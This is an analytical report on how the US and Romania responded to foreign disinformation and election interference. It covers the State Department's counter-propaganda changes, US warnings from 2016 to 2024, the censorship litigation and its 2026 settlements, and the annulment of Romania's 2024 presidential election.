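In September 2025 the State Department told European governments that it was ending the memoranda signed the year before, according to AllSides' *US ends international push to combat fake news from hostile states*. The same month Darren Beattie, the acting head of public diplomacy, announced that the department was dismantling what remained of the GEC's former activities, as NCLA reported. The administration also closed units that tracked foreign influence at the FBI and in the office of the director of national intelligence. An article in The National Interest (2026) noted that these closures contradicted Trump's new National Security Strategy, which treated foreign influence as a threat to American sovereignty and gave it more attention than any earlier strategy had.

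The lawsuit ended on 1 April 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The State Department promised not to use technology to "knowingly or intentionally" suppress, demonetize or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or American media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). By then the State Department agreed with the plaintiffs, and the Justice Department, which was defending it in court, announced the settlement as the righting of a "historic wrong". No judge or jury had decided whether the GEC broke the law, and the government had no reason to seek a ruling because it wanted to blame the previous administration.

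The decree may also restrict less than either side suggests. A future office could still expose Russian websites. It might even be allowed to fund the work abroad of a group that also rated American newspapers, as long as officials did not know about the ratings or intend them. The plaintiffs originally complained about indirect effects of this kind, and the word "knowingly" leaves room for a new argument about them.

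### Asking embassies to do the work

Two days before the settlement, Gedeon (2026), in *US directs embassies to team up against foreign ‘hostility’*, reported in *The Guardian* that Rubio had ordered every American embassy and consulate to campaign against foreign propaganda. His cable gave diplomats five goals: counter hostile messages, widen access to information, expose what adversaries were doing, support local voices friendly to the United States, and promote the country's own story. He told them to coordinate with the military's psychological operations unit and recommended X, Musk's platform, as a tool. Asked about the cable, the State Department told Reuters it would use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression (Satter, 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*).

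Embassies do have some advantages, since they know the local press and can speak to an editor the same day. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Russia, China and Iran, welcomed the cable as a sign that the government was taking the problem seriously again. FDD added that many of the ideas were old. The State Department had worked with local influencers against the Islamic State, and a military psychological operations unit had supported the embassy in Colombia against drug trafficking in the 1990s.

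An embassy in Nairobi may see one planted article and have no way of knowing that the same operators placed three others in Lagos and Cairo. The Active Measures Working Group had analysts in Washington who could compare material from different countries. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, similarly objected that Rubio was asking busy embassies to take on well-funded, years-long campaigns after closing the office that could have coordinated their work. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, had dealt with the GEC and thought it had rightly concentrated on foreign interference.

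The cable's main suggestion for uncovering fakes was Community Notes, a feature that lets X users attach corrections to posts. Uren doubts it will help much. Notes correct individual claims but do not identify the network behind a post. X also publishes a note only when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so operators can keep one from appearing by using fake accounts to make opinion look divided. Before Musk took over, the company tried to find and remove such networks across the platform.

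The cable's definition of propaganda is a bigger problem. According to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, it included messages meant to "shift blame to the United States". Plenty of honest foreign journalism does that, as do many foreign politicians with no tie to Moscow or Beijing. An embassy that applied the definition literally would treat criticism as a hostile act, and local reporters would soon notice. The EU's FIMI concept largely avoids this problem.

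The cable told embassies to recruit influencers, academics and community leaders to carry the message, so that it would seem to come from the community. This is ordinary public diplomacy if the recruits disclose who pays them, but if they don't, it resembles the Information Research Department's work with British journalists.

Working with the Pentagon carries a similar risk, since it used fake accounts to disparage Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Uren argues that the two departments have different aims, because a military deception usually serves one operation, while diplomats need people to keep trusting them. Closer contact could also restrain the military, because ambassadors who know about a plan like the vaccine campaign have a better chance of stopping it. The cable's effect will depend on which department has the final say, which Rubio's published goals do not settle.

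Lawfare's *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026), an essay by a law professor, criticised the choice of X, drawing attention to the government's endorsement of one company's product as an "innovative" tool for its foreign messaging. The GEC's opponents had accused it of using private technology companies to favour some speakers over others. A government that recommends one owner's platform to all its embassies can be suspected of the same favouritism by the other side, though recommending a platform is much milder than cutting off a newspaper's advertising.

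Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reported in October that the State Department had explained its strategy at the request of legislators, who were wary of the administration's methods as the midterm elections approached. The strategy still relied on influencers, left the work to individual diplomatic posts, and presented free expression as the main answer to disinformation. But the department had not entirely stopped analysing foreign propaganda.

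## American warnings about election interference, 2016–2024

The Global Engagement Center dealt with foreign audiences. When a foreign state aimed an operation at American voters, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were responsible for warning them. They had to do so during campaigns in which the sitting president was running or supporting a candidate, so almost any warning could look like help for one side.

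### Four months in 2016

On 14 June 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian government hackers had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. The DNC itself had given the newspaper the story. The next day a persona called Guccifer 2.0 began publishing stolen documents, and on 22 July WikiLeaks posted about 20,000 of the DNC's emails. The American government did not officially blame Russia until 7 October, a month before the election.

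The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, a bipartisan report from 2020, gives the fullest account of the delay. Part of the delay was unrelated to politics. In mid-July 2016 most officials still thought the break-in was ordinary spying and did not expect Russia to use the material against a candidate. Later the agencies needed time to agree on what they could prove. Avril Haines, a deputy national security adviser, wanted the case "absolutely solid" because the government could not risk having to retract an accusation in the middle of a campaign. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, recalled that on 1 October the administration had still not decided to name Russia or settled who should do it.

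The fear of seeming partisan made all of this slower. President Obama spent much of September and October campaigning for Hillary Clinton, and the stolen emails hurt Clinton, so an accusation against Russia could look like the White House helping its own candidate. Donald Trump was also telling supporters that the election was rigged, and officials worried that a warning about Russian hackers would seem to confirm it. Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, spoke of "not doing the Russians' dirty work for them". (The posts by Trump that the committee quotes date from mid-October, after the accusation, but he had been saying the same thing since August.)

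The White House hoped that both parties would speak out together about Russian interference. Officials briefed the leaders of Congress on 8 September 2016. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, warning "you security people" that they might be letting others use them. Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was also there and remembered McConnell asking whether a public letter would itself add to doubts about the election. McConnell may well have said both, and the White House shared the second worry. On 22 September two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, publicly accused Russian intelligence agencies of trying to influence the election, the first such accusation from anyone in government. On 28 September the leaders of both parties sent state election officials a letter about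 cyberattacks that did not mention Russia.

In September 2016, FBI director James Comey offered to write a newspaper article about the interference. By October he thought the election was too near for the FBI to sign anything, although he agreed with the statement blaming Russia. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Department of Homeland Security issued it without him at about 3:30 p.m. on 7 October. At 4:03 the *Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which Trump boasted of groping women, and about half an hour later WikiLeaks began releasing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, had expected the statement to lead the front pages, but it received little attention.

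The administration had more faith in private warnings. Obama confronted President Putin at a summit in China on 5 September, and several officials believed this worked because they saw no attempt to alter votes. But the committee found that Russian military intelligence was still looking for weaknesses in county election websites in October. Days before the vote, the agency sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials in Florida. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, thought Russia could have done more and chose not to, but she accepted that nobody could be sure.

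Republicans attacked the administration despite its caution. In the *Summary Table of Findings*, the House Intelligence Committee's Republican majority judged the October statement ineffective. Five Republican senators called the administration paralysed and incompetent, according to Vote Smart's *Rubio, Colleagues Criticize Response to Russian Interference in 2016 Election*. One of them, Marco Rubio, later became secretary of state and closed the office that succeeded the Global Engagement Center.

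### Did exposure work in 2020?

In 2020 Russia favoured the sitting president, but his own officials exposed its operation. On 7 August William Evanina, the government's senior counterintelligence official, said that Russia was trying to denigrate Joe Biden. He named Andriy Derkach, a pro-Russian member of Ukraine's parliament who was publicizing leaked phone calls, and the Treasury sanctioned Derkach a month later. In October voters received threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, and officials blamed Iran within two days.

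In 2023, the political scientist Dov Levin published a study of whether this exposure affected voters. He surveyed Americans about the 2020 election and found no sign that the Russian effort against Biden had changed how they voted. Earlier surveys had detected an effect of Russia's 2016 intervention, and Levin's sample was 17 to 34% larger than theirs, so an effect of similar size should have been visible. He concluded that the exposure had made the operation less effective.

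Democrats made up 39.5% of Levin's respondents, against an estimated 35% of voters in 2016, and they had the most reason to dismiss damaging stories about Biden. Levin got similar results when he excluded them, so they probably don't explain his findings. It is harder to show that the exposure was the cause, because people who believed the intelligence agencies may differ in other ways from those who didn't, and a survey cannot fully account for those differences. The operation may also have been weaker than the one in 2016, when Russia had thousands of genuine emails that newsrooms wanted. Derkach's recordings got much less attention, and editors who remembered 2016 may have ignored them even without the warning.

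The result also covers only one kind of operation, leaks meant to damage a well-known candidate. Levin left out the fake news site PeaceData, which closed before it had drawn many readers, and the Iranian emails, which numbered only about 25,000. This was sensible, since neither was likely to change many votes with or without a warning. But the study gives less guidance on warnings about staged videos from anonymous accounts, the main Russian method four years later.

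### Faster accusations in 2024

By 2024 the government had a set procedure for deciding whether to warn the public, which ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* describes. Analysts from several agencies first judge whether the intelligence is credible. Senior officials then recommend a public warning, a private one or none. If they recommend a public one, the heads of nine departments and agencies decide whether to issue it. They may not consider partisan politics or use a warning to discourage lawful speech. A group decision makes it harder for one official to suppress or exaggerate a warning, but it gives less protection against a president who wants to do either, because the president appoints all nine.

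In August 2024 Trump's campaign announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Just over a week later, on 19 August, ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps to protect elections, blamed Iran. ABC News' *How lessons learned from the 2016 campaign led US officials* contrasts this speed with the weeks of agonizing in 2016. The 2024 case was also easier, because a Democratic administration was announcing a hack of the Republican candidate's campaign and could say that Iran had gone after both campaigns.

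The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab 2024) kept a public list of accusations of foreign interference for both the 2020 and 2024 elections. Accusations on the 2024 list had to concern interference by mainly digital means, offer something new, and relate to the election. When the lab opened that list in October 2024, American agencies had made almost half of the 40 or so accusations. WIRED reported fuller totals from the lab, with the government making 33 of 84 accusations for 2020 and 40 of 80 for 2024. On those figures, the government's share rose from 39% to 50%, partly because officials made seven more accusations than in 2020 and partly because everyone else made 11 fewer.

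The lab also scored each accusation against 18 statements about the accuser's credibility, objectivity and evidence. It found that platforms gave more evidence than government agencies, which sometimes relied on secret material. Its totals don't measure whether a warning reached voters or changed their minds. A claim by a president could also qualify as newsworthy regardless of the evidence.

Many official warnings were too general to be of much use. ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) said in September that foreign actors probably saw an advantage in amplifying controversial issues and divisive rhetoric. That was true, but it would not have helped a voter recognize any particular fake, and it might have made some voters suspect a neighbour's angry post. In October, FDD's *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024) proposed that the government estimate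 an operation's reach and impact whenever it disclosed one to the public. The proposal is sound, though officials often have no good estimate, and a low figure would raise the question of why they had issued a warning.

### A fake video in Bucks County

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election, several linked social media accounts posted a video that seemed to come from a counting room in Bucks County, a closely divided part of Pennsylvania, the most important swing state. In the video, someone opens envelopes of ballots, curses Trump, tears up the ballots marked for him and keeps those marked for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. Perez, Lyngaas and colleagues (2024), in *US intelligence assesses Russian operatives behind fake video showing Pennsylvania ballots*, found at least nine other accounts run by the same group, on platforms from Facebook to Truth Social. Many of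 the accounts mixed support for Trump with QAnon conspiracy theories.

Residents complained to the authorities, and a local police chief called the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. Within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024), election officials and police had declared the video a fake. The envelopes in the video were the wrong shade of green and too glossy, and none had a voter's return address. Pennsylvania law also forbids officials to open mail-in ballots before 7 a.m. on election day. Schorn would not explain how her office had reached its conclusion because she did not want to help future forgers.

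All three members of the county's bipartisan election board signed a statement. The county's Republican committee published its own that afternoon or evening, after consulting its lawyers and the Trump campaign's. The committee listed the errors in the envelopes, said no election employee matched the person in the video, and told Republicans that its own chair and staff had voted by mail. *Video Claiming To Show Destruction Of Trump Mail-In Ballots In Bucks County* (Payne, 2024) includes the committee's full statement. Pat Poprik, the committee's chair, told CNN that calls were coming from well beyond Pennsylvania and that the video was "just scaring voters".

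The local Democrats handled the video worse. *Video Showing Destruction Of Bucks County Ballot Is Fake* (2024), a local report, quotes Steve Santarsiero, who chaired the county party, calling it a "despicable attempt by supporters of Donald Trump" to cast doubt on postal voting. He had no evidence of who had made it, and here too the first guess was wrong. In the 1980s, Dennis Kux's working group had kept quiet when it lacked such evidence.

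The X user who had popularized the video then deleted the post and shared other people's messages calling it fake. America PAC, the group Elon Musk had set up to support Trump, also denounced the video. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, recognized the user's account from Storm-1516, the Russian operation that VIGINUM later documented, and said it had shared the operation's first story in August 2023. CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024) dates Linvill's public post to the Wednesday, which must be a mistake, because the video did not appear until Thursday.

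On Friday night, a little over a day after the video appeared, ODNI (2024) published a joint statement with the FBI and CISA. The agencies assessed that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video, based on the information they had and on earlier Russian operations. They gave no further evidence and noted that local officials had already refuted the video's content. The agencies told the public less than Linvill and the county Republicans had. They did not say where the video had circulated or which Russians were responsible, as The Washington Times (2024) pointed out.

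The federal statement still helped, since only the government could say with authority that Russia had made the video. But the people most likely to believe the video were Republicans who distrusted postal voting, and the fastest and most detailed answer they got came from local Republicans. No earlier case in this history had a messenger so well placed. This response depended on a county party that preferred to reassure its voters and on a forgery with mistakes that any election clerk could spot.

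No one knows how many people went on believing the video. No survey compared people who saw only the video with people who also saw the correction. KENS 5 (2024) reported that one since-deleted post had drawn more than 580,000 views, and that people were still reposting copies on Friday. Russia was not deterred. A week later, ODNI (2024) and the same two agencies identified another Russian fake, in which men who claimed to be from Haiti boasted of voting illegally in Georgia.

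The same week also showed a limit of federal help. Cliff Maloney, who ran a pro-Trump canvassing group in Pennsylvania, claimed in a post that nobody lived at an Erie address where 53 people were registered to vote. The address was a Benedictine monastery, and the sisters replied that they lived there. Intelligence agencies were not supposed to judge an American's claim about American voters, so the sisters and state officials had to answer it, and the post stayed up.

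### Seizures and charges

The government also used the courts to seize web domains. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 used by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of real newspapers. With its request to the court, it published the Russian contractors' internal planning documents, which gave outsiders far more to examine than intelligence agencies usually release. A month later, DFRLab found the operation publishing new material at about the same rate as before the seizure.

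On the same day, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to launder money and to break the law on registering foreign agents. They alleged that the pair were behind RT's hidden payments to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that hired well-known right-wing commentators. Both defendants are out of reach of American courts, so a trial is unlikely. But YouTube removed Tenet's channel within a day or so, and the company shut down. Tenet had taken months to build and depended on its reputation with Americans, so it was much harder to replace than a web address.

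Prosecutors charged no Americans. They described two of the commentators as victims who had been told the money came from a rich European investor, and several commentators said publicly that they had been deceived. This probably limited the political damage, because conservatives who liked the programmes could believe the Justice Department and still like them.

After the election, FDD (2024) concluded that the year's foreign campaigns had produced no measurable results and that researchers had exposed many of them before they gained an audience. It also noted that the effect of such material is hard to assess and that the best-hidden operations may have escaped notice. The year's most disruptive episode involved hoax bomb threats rather than propaganda. On election day, someone using Russian email addresses sent the threats to polling stations in several states. Jen Easterly, the head of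 CISA, cautioned that the addresses alone did not prove that the Russian government was behind the threats.

### The laptop and the platforms

Social media companies could remove a foreign account in minutes, and officials wanted to tell them which ones to look at. After 2016, the FBI and Homeland Security met regularly with the large platforms. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned them to expect another "hack and leak" operation like the one against the DNC.

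On 14 October 2020 the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden, had left at a Delaware repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the article, and Facebook limited its spread until fact-checkers could review it. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, but declined to comment when Facebook asked about it on the day the article appeared. Five days later 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying that the affair had the marks of a Russian operation, though they admitted they had no evidence of one. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said there was no sign of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence when they tried Hunter Biden in 2024.

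Twitter dropped its block on the story within two days. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2024 that the company should not have demoted it. No evidence has emerged that an FBI official asked either company to suppress the story, and Trump, not Biden, was president at the time. But the FBI had warned the companies to expect a Russian leak without being able to say what it would contain, then said nothing useful when a real story fitting that description appeared. The vague warning did more harm than good here, because it led private companies to restrict true reporting about a candidate three weeks before an election.

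Officials and platforms sometimes communicated through researchers. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) describes how the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the company Graphika and DFRLab monitored false claims about voting in 2020. State and local election officials could report claims to the partnership, which passed some of them to the platforms. By its own count, the platforms acted on 35% of the web addresses it sent, usually by adding a label, and did nothing about the rest.

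Critics in Congress said the partnership let the government do through universities what it could not lawfully do itself. The researchers replied that they had chosen their own cases and that the platforms had made their own decisions. The 35% figure gives some support to the claim about the platforms, since companies obeying orders would have acted more often. The researchers had a weaker defense of their choice of whom to monitor. Fear of foreign interference had prompted much of the work, but the accounts that most often spread false claims about the 2020 election belonged to Americans, including the president. Whatever the partnership's intentions, people whose posts it flagged had reason to see it as a body set up to counter Russia that had ended up monitoring them.

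The Disinformation Governance Board made this suspicion much easier to believe. The Department of Homeland Security announced the board in April 2022 to coordinate its offices' work on disinformation, but did not at first explain what powers it would have. Republicans asked whether it would monitor Americans and pressure social media companies. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August. The board never met, but its name suggested a government body that ruled on truth, and critics kept citing the board long after it had closed.

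### *Murthy v. Missouri*

In May 2022 the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration. Several people whose posts had been removed or restricted by platforms joined the suit. The plaintiffs argued that officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring companies to censor opinions about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop.

The strongest version of the charge is that a government can censor through private companies without ordering them to remove a post. A company that faces antitrust cases and possible new regulation has to take an official's anger seriously, even if the official mentions no penalty. White House staff complained repeatedly about posts on vaccines while the administration was publicly discussing whether to make platforms legally liable for what they carried. Users whose posts disappear see only the company's decision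 and cannot find out the reasons for it. On this view, the government can suppress lawful and sometimes accurate speech, and nobody will be able to prove it in court.

In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, ordered many officials to stop pressing social media platforms to suppress posts. An appeals court narrowed his order but found that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably suppressed millions of posts. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office says the case uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents. It also quotes three dissenting Supreme Court justices, who called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

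The Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury the court could trace to the government and remedy. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often used their own judgement. Jill Hines, a health activist who had the strongest claim, could at most link some past restrictions to officials, and could not show that more were likely. The majority also said that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared clearly wrong.

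The court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, so its ruling did not clear the Biden administration. The plaintiffs had failed to link official pressure to particular removals, and that link was central to their case, not a technicality. The ruling does not answer the dissenters' worry that nobody may ever be able to show standing if officials apply pressure privately enough.

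While the case was in the courts, federal agencies cut back their contact with platforms, including about foreign accounts. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2024 that this had left the country more vulnerable than in 2020. By that summer, officials said they had resumed sharing information. The lawsuit was mainly about Americans' opinions on a pandemic, but it also slowed warnings about Russian personas, even though hardly anyone had objected to those warnings.

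### How the case ended

The case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs seek more evidence of standing. Trump returned to office two months later and declared by executive order that the previous administration had trampled on free speech. The government was now defending itself against a claim the president had endorsed. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the plaintiffs, left the suit because he had become head of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants.

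The two sides signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later. The *Consent Decree* of the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrower than the celebrations suggested. For ten years it bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to get posts removed. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency breaks it, the court can do little more than order the agency to withdraw a statement. It does not bind the White House, where the plaintiffs had traced the worst of the pressure. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the Brownstone Institute, which sympathized with the plaintiffs, called the concessions "decorative".

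The politicians who had brought the case described it very differently. Eric Schmitt filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general before becoming a senator, and his Senate office announced that "Missouri struck first, and we won big" (Office of Senator Schmitt, 2026). The office of his successor as attorney general claimed that the government had acknowledged censorship by the Biden administration in the decree. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, replies that the passage in question only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and that the parties agreed the settlement was not an admission of anything. She also notes that two of the passage's three subjects, the laptop and the 2020 election, came before Biden took office.

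DiResta is not a neutral source, because she was research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory when it helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership, but the text of the decree supports her on these points. However, the decree opens with a long quotation of Trump's accusation from his executive order, which a casual reader could easily mistake for the court's finding. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar case, brought by the writer Alex Berenson, and described the Biden years in much the same terms.

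The defence against the censorship charge is stronger for officials who told a platform that an account belonged to Russian intelligence than for White House staff who berated companies over Americans' posts about vaccines. The former were giving the platform information that it could check and ignore, which the settlement expressly allows. The phrase "the censorship regime" came to cover both, along with university research and State Department grants, which let critics use the worst examples to discredit everything else. Officials made this easier by calling all of it work against disinformation, regardless of whose speech was involved.

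The settlement would not have stopped the agencies from blaming Russia for the Bucks County video, because they did not threaten anyone or ask any platform to do anything. But by the time the parties signed it, the administration had closed or cut back the federal offices that had tracked such operations.

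## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the 2024 presidential election twelve days after a surprising result. By comparison, American officials took almost four months in 2016 to publicly blame Russia for hacking the Democrats. The court acted on notes in which the security services described a covert campaign on TikTok and hinted that a foreign state was behind it. Cancelling an election is a much stronger remedy than exposing an operation or removing its accounts, and the public could check little of the evidence.

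### Twelve days

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with no party backing, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% at the start of the month and at 10.6% in the last surveys before the vote. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a pro-European candidate, in a run-off on 8 December.

Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, and the Court ordered a recount. On 28 November President Klaus Iohannis called a meeting of the Supreme Council of National Defence to consider notes from the security services. In its press release, the Council mentioned cyberattacks and an unnamed candidate whom TikTok had favoured, but the notes stayed secret. On 2 December the Court confirmed the result. Iohannis declassified the notes two days later, and on 6 December the Court reopened the matter on its own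 initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

Both remaining candidates condemned the ruling. Lasconi accused the authorities of leading the country into anarchy, and Georgescu called the decision a coup in official form (Cristescu, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*).

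Dobrescu (2025) summarizes the Court's reasons in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. Georgescu's election material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires, his promoters had exploited the platforms' algorithms, and he had declared that he spent nothing, which the notes contradicted. The Court mentioned national sovereignty but did not explicitly accuse any foreign state. The legal grounds for the annulment were therefore unlabelled material and undeclared money, although much of the public argument was about Russia.

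### What the notes showed

Most of the detail came from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), the domestic intelligence agency. Its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The accounts did not share internet addresses, as accounts in crude bot networks often do. The SRI took this as a sign of careful concealment, but accounts run by 25,000 separate people would also have different addresses.

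On a Telegram channel that had 1,088 subscribers on election day, organizers told supporters which hashtags to use and how to get around TikTok's checks, for example by screen-recording a video so that the app would treat the copy as original. TikTok examined 1,183 accounts that had used one campaign hashtag and found 76 that existed only to promote Georgescu. Another 81 had been opened after the Telegram channel, and TikTok traced the rest to real people who had posted voluntarily. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes the methods as sophisticated but says that such coordination is not inherently illegal.

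The evidence about money was stronger because TikTok had confirmed part of it. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian with a background in cryptocurrency companies, paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who were promoting Georgescu, and some payments came after the campaign had legally ended. Separately, a South African company offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero, but it remained unclear whether he had known about or arranged the spending.

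The agencies disagreed about how much of Georgescu's support was artificial. The SRI wrote that the coordinated campaign had secured his first place. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, which Iohannis released at the same time, reported no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. It placed the surge to hundreds of millions of views after 25 November, when Georgescu was already famous for having won.

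### What they implied about Russia

None of these notes contains direct evidence that Russia ran or paid for Georgescu's campaign. The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)'s *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, launched from computers in over 33 countries, and stolen passwords on Russian cybercrime sites. The SRI thought the scale pointed to a state, but admitted that it had no "clear data on the attacker or on the impact on the electoral process".

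The same note includes an allegation that a "state actor" coordinated the TikTok accounts, without naming the state or giving a basis. A few lines later, the SRI reports TikTok's view that the accounts belonged to coordinated volunteers. Both statements could be true, since a foreign state could organize real volunteers, but the note contains evidence only for the second.

The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes how Russia interferes in elections generally and why Moscow regards Romania as an enemy. This makes Russian involvement more plausible, but the document does not mention Georgescu and offers no evidence specific to his campaign. TikTok had found a network tied to Russia's Sputnik that targeted Romanians and Moldovans, but the SRI did not say whether the network had supported Georgescu.

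Some critics overstated the opposite case. The Brussels Signal opinion piece *Zero evidence* (2025) said the documents did not suggest any foreign funding, which overlooks the South African company. It was right that the documents showed no Russian money.

### A governing party's campaign

The Interior Ministry's more specific argument about Russia concerned a campaign by about 130 influencers, recruited through FameUp, a marketplace for online promotion. They described an ideal president under a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality". They named no candidate, but Georgescu's name appeared in the comments under their videos. The ministry called the campaign "identical" to one that Russia had run in Ukraine, and suspected that the company that ordered it was fake.

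Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the client for the videos was the National Liberal Party, which was part of the government. The country's tax authority had traced the payments, according to Euronews (2024). The party's contractor, Kensington Communications, had commissioned the videos, which drew 2.4 million views. In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington said that somebody had changed its hashtag on FameUp without its involvement. It promised to file a criminal complaint.

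IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* overstates this evidence in its title. The party seems to have paid for a vague campaign that Georgescu's supporters then took over in the comments, some of them from accounts that looked fake. Nobody has shown that the Liberals wanted to help him. The evidence also doesn't cast doubt on Peșchir's payments or the Telegram instructions. But the ministry had identified a Russian method in a campaign that a Romanian governing party had ordered, and the Court annulled the election before anyone outside the government could test that judgement. The tax authority's findings became public within weeks, so the error could have been corrected with a short delay.

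Later evidence has not settled Russia's role. In May 2025 the investigative outlet VSquare found that Russian influence was still unproven. TikTok removed three covert networks in Romania in December 2024, only one of which focused on supporting Georgescu. It also reported blocking or removing 63.8 million fake likes there between September and December, but that total covers all kinds of content and doesn't show who benefited.

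### The standards for cancelling a vote

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, answered a request for guidance with its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission declined to judge the Romanian ruling, but the report sets out standards that readers can use to assess it.

A court may cancel a vote only as a last resort, on clearly established facts, and only if the irregularities may have changed the outcome. It does not have to prove that they did, a requirement the Venice Commission considers too strict. A court that acts on its own initiative needs a clear legal basis, must let the affected candidates respond, and must explain what evidence convinced it. Success online is not an offence in itself, so judges must ask whether the candidate or a supporter broke a rule.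 Judges may not rely solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders could not verify the decision.

The Commission's position gives defenders of the annulment some support. It accepts that foreign interference and hidden campaign money can justify a new election, and that campaign finance rules mean little if judges can never enforce them. Lasconi had also beaten the third-placed candidate by fewer than 3,000 votes, so a distortion much too small to explain Georgescu's lead could still have decided who faced him. And the Court had two days before a run-off that might have made him president, after which any remedy would have been harder. Simina Tănăsescu, who now leads the Court, defended the ruling in November 2026, saying that it was not an isolated case in Europe (ACTMedia, *Constitutional Court's head*, 2026).

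Courts in Austria and Ukraine had also annulled presidential run-offs, but for faults in running and counting the vote, which investigators can examine in records and ballots. Austria's court did so in 2016 because officials had mishandled postal votes and leaked early results, and Ukraine's did so in 2004 because of widespread fraud. Romania's Court found that a campaign had distorted what voters thought, which is much harder to establish. It did not estimate how many votes the campaign had swayed, although the Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require a probable effect on the result rather than just a possible one.

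The procedure was even weaker. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had had no chance to answer the accusations. In a decision he received in March 2025, the court rejected his case, mainly because the rights he relied on don't cover presidential elections like Romania's. It did not rule on whether he should have had a chance to answer. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards. In Novacovici's interview *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (2026), Augustin Zegrean, a former president of Romania's Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black stain on that court's history.

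The rule on classified intelligence is the hardest to apply. Iohannis had published the notes before the Court ruled, so judges who cited them were not citing secret documents. But the notes mostly state conclusions, without the account lists or technical records behind them, so Romanian readers had to take those conclusions on trust. France's VIGINUM, by contrast, publishes links and web addresses that let outsiders retrace its work.

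Iohannis could have improved matters by publishing the notes on 28 November, when he already had them and the Court was still considering the first requests for annulment. The Court could then have asked Georgescu, Peșchir and TikTok to respond before it confirmed the result. Instead it confirmed the vote and reversed itself four days later, which made the second decision look political even to people who disliked Georgescu. The decision would also have been easier to defend if the Court had based it on the undeclared money, the one allegation that outsiders could partly check.

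### Vance's criticism and the replies

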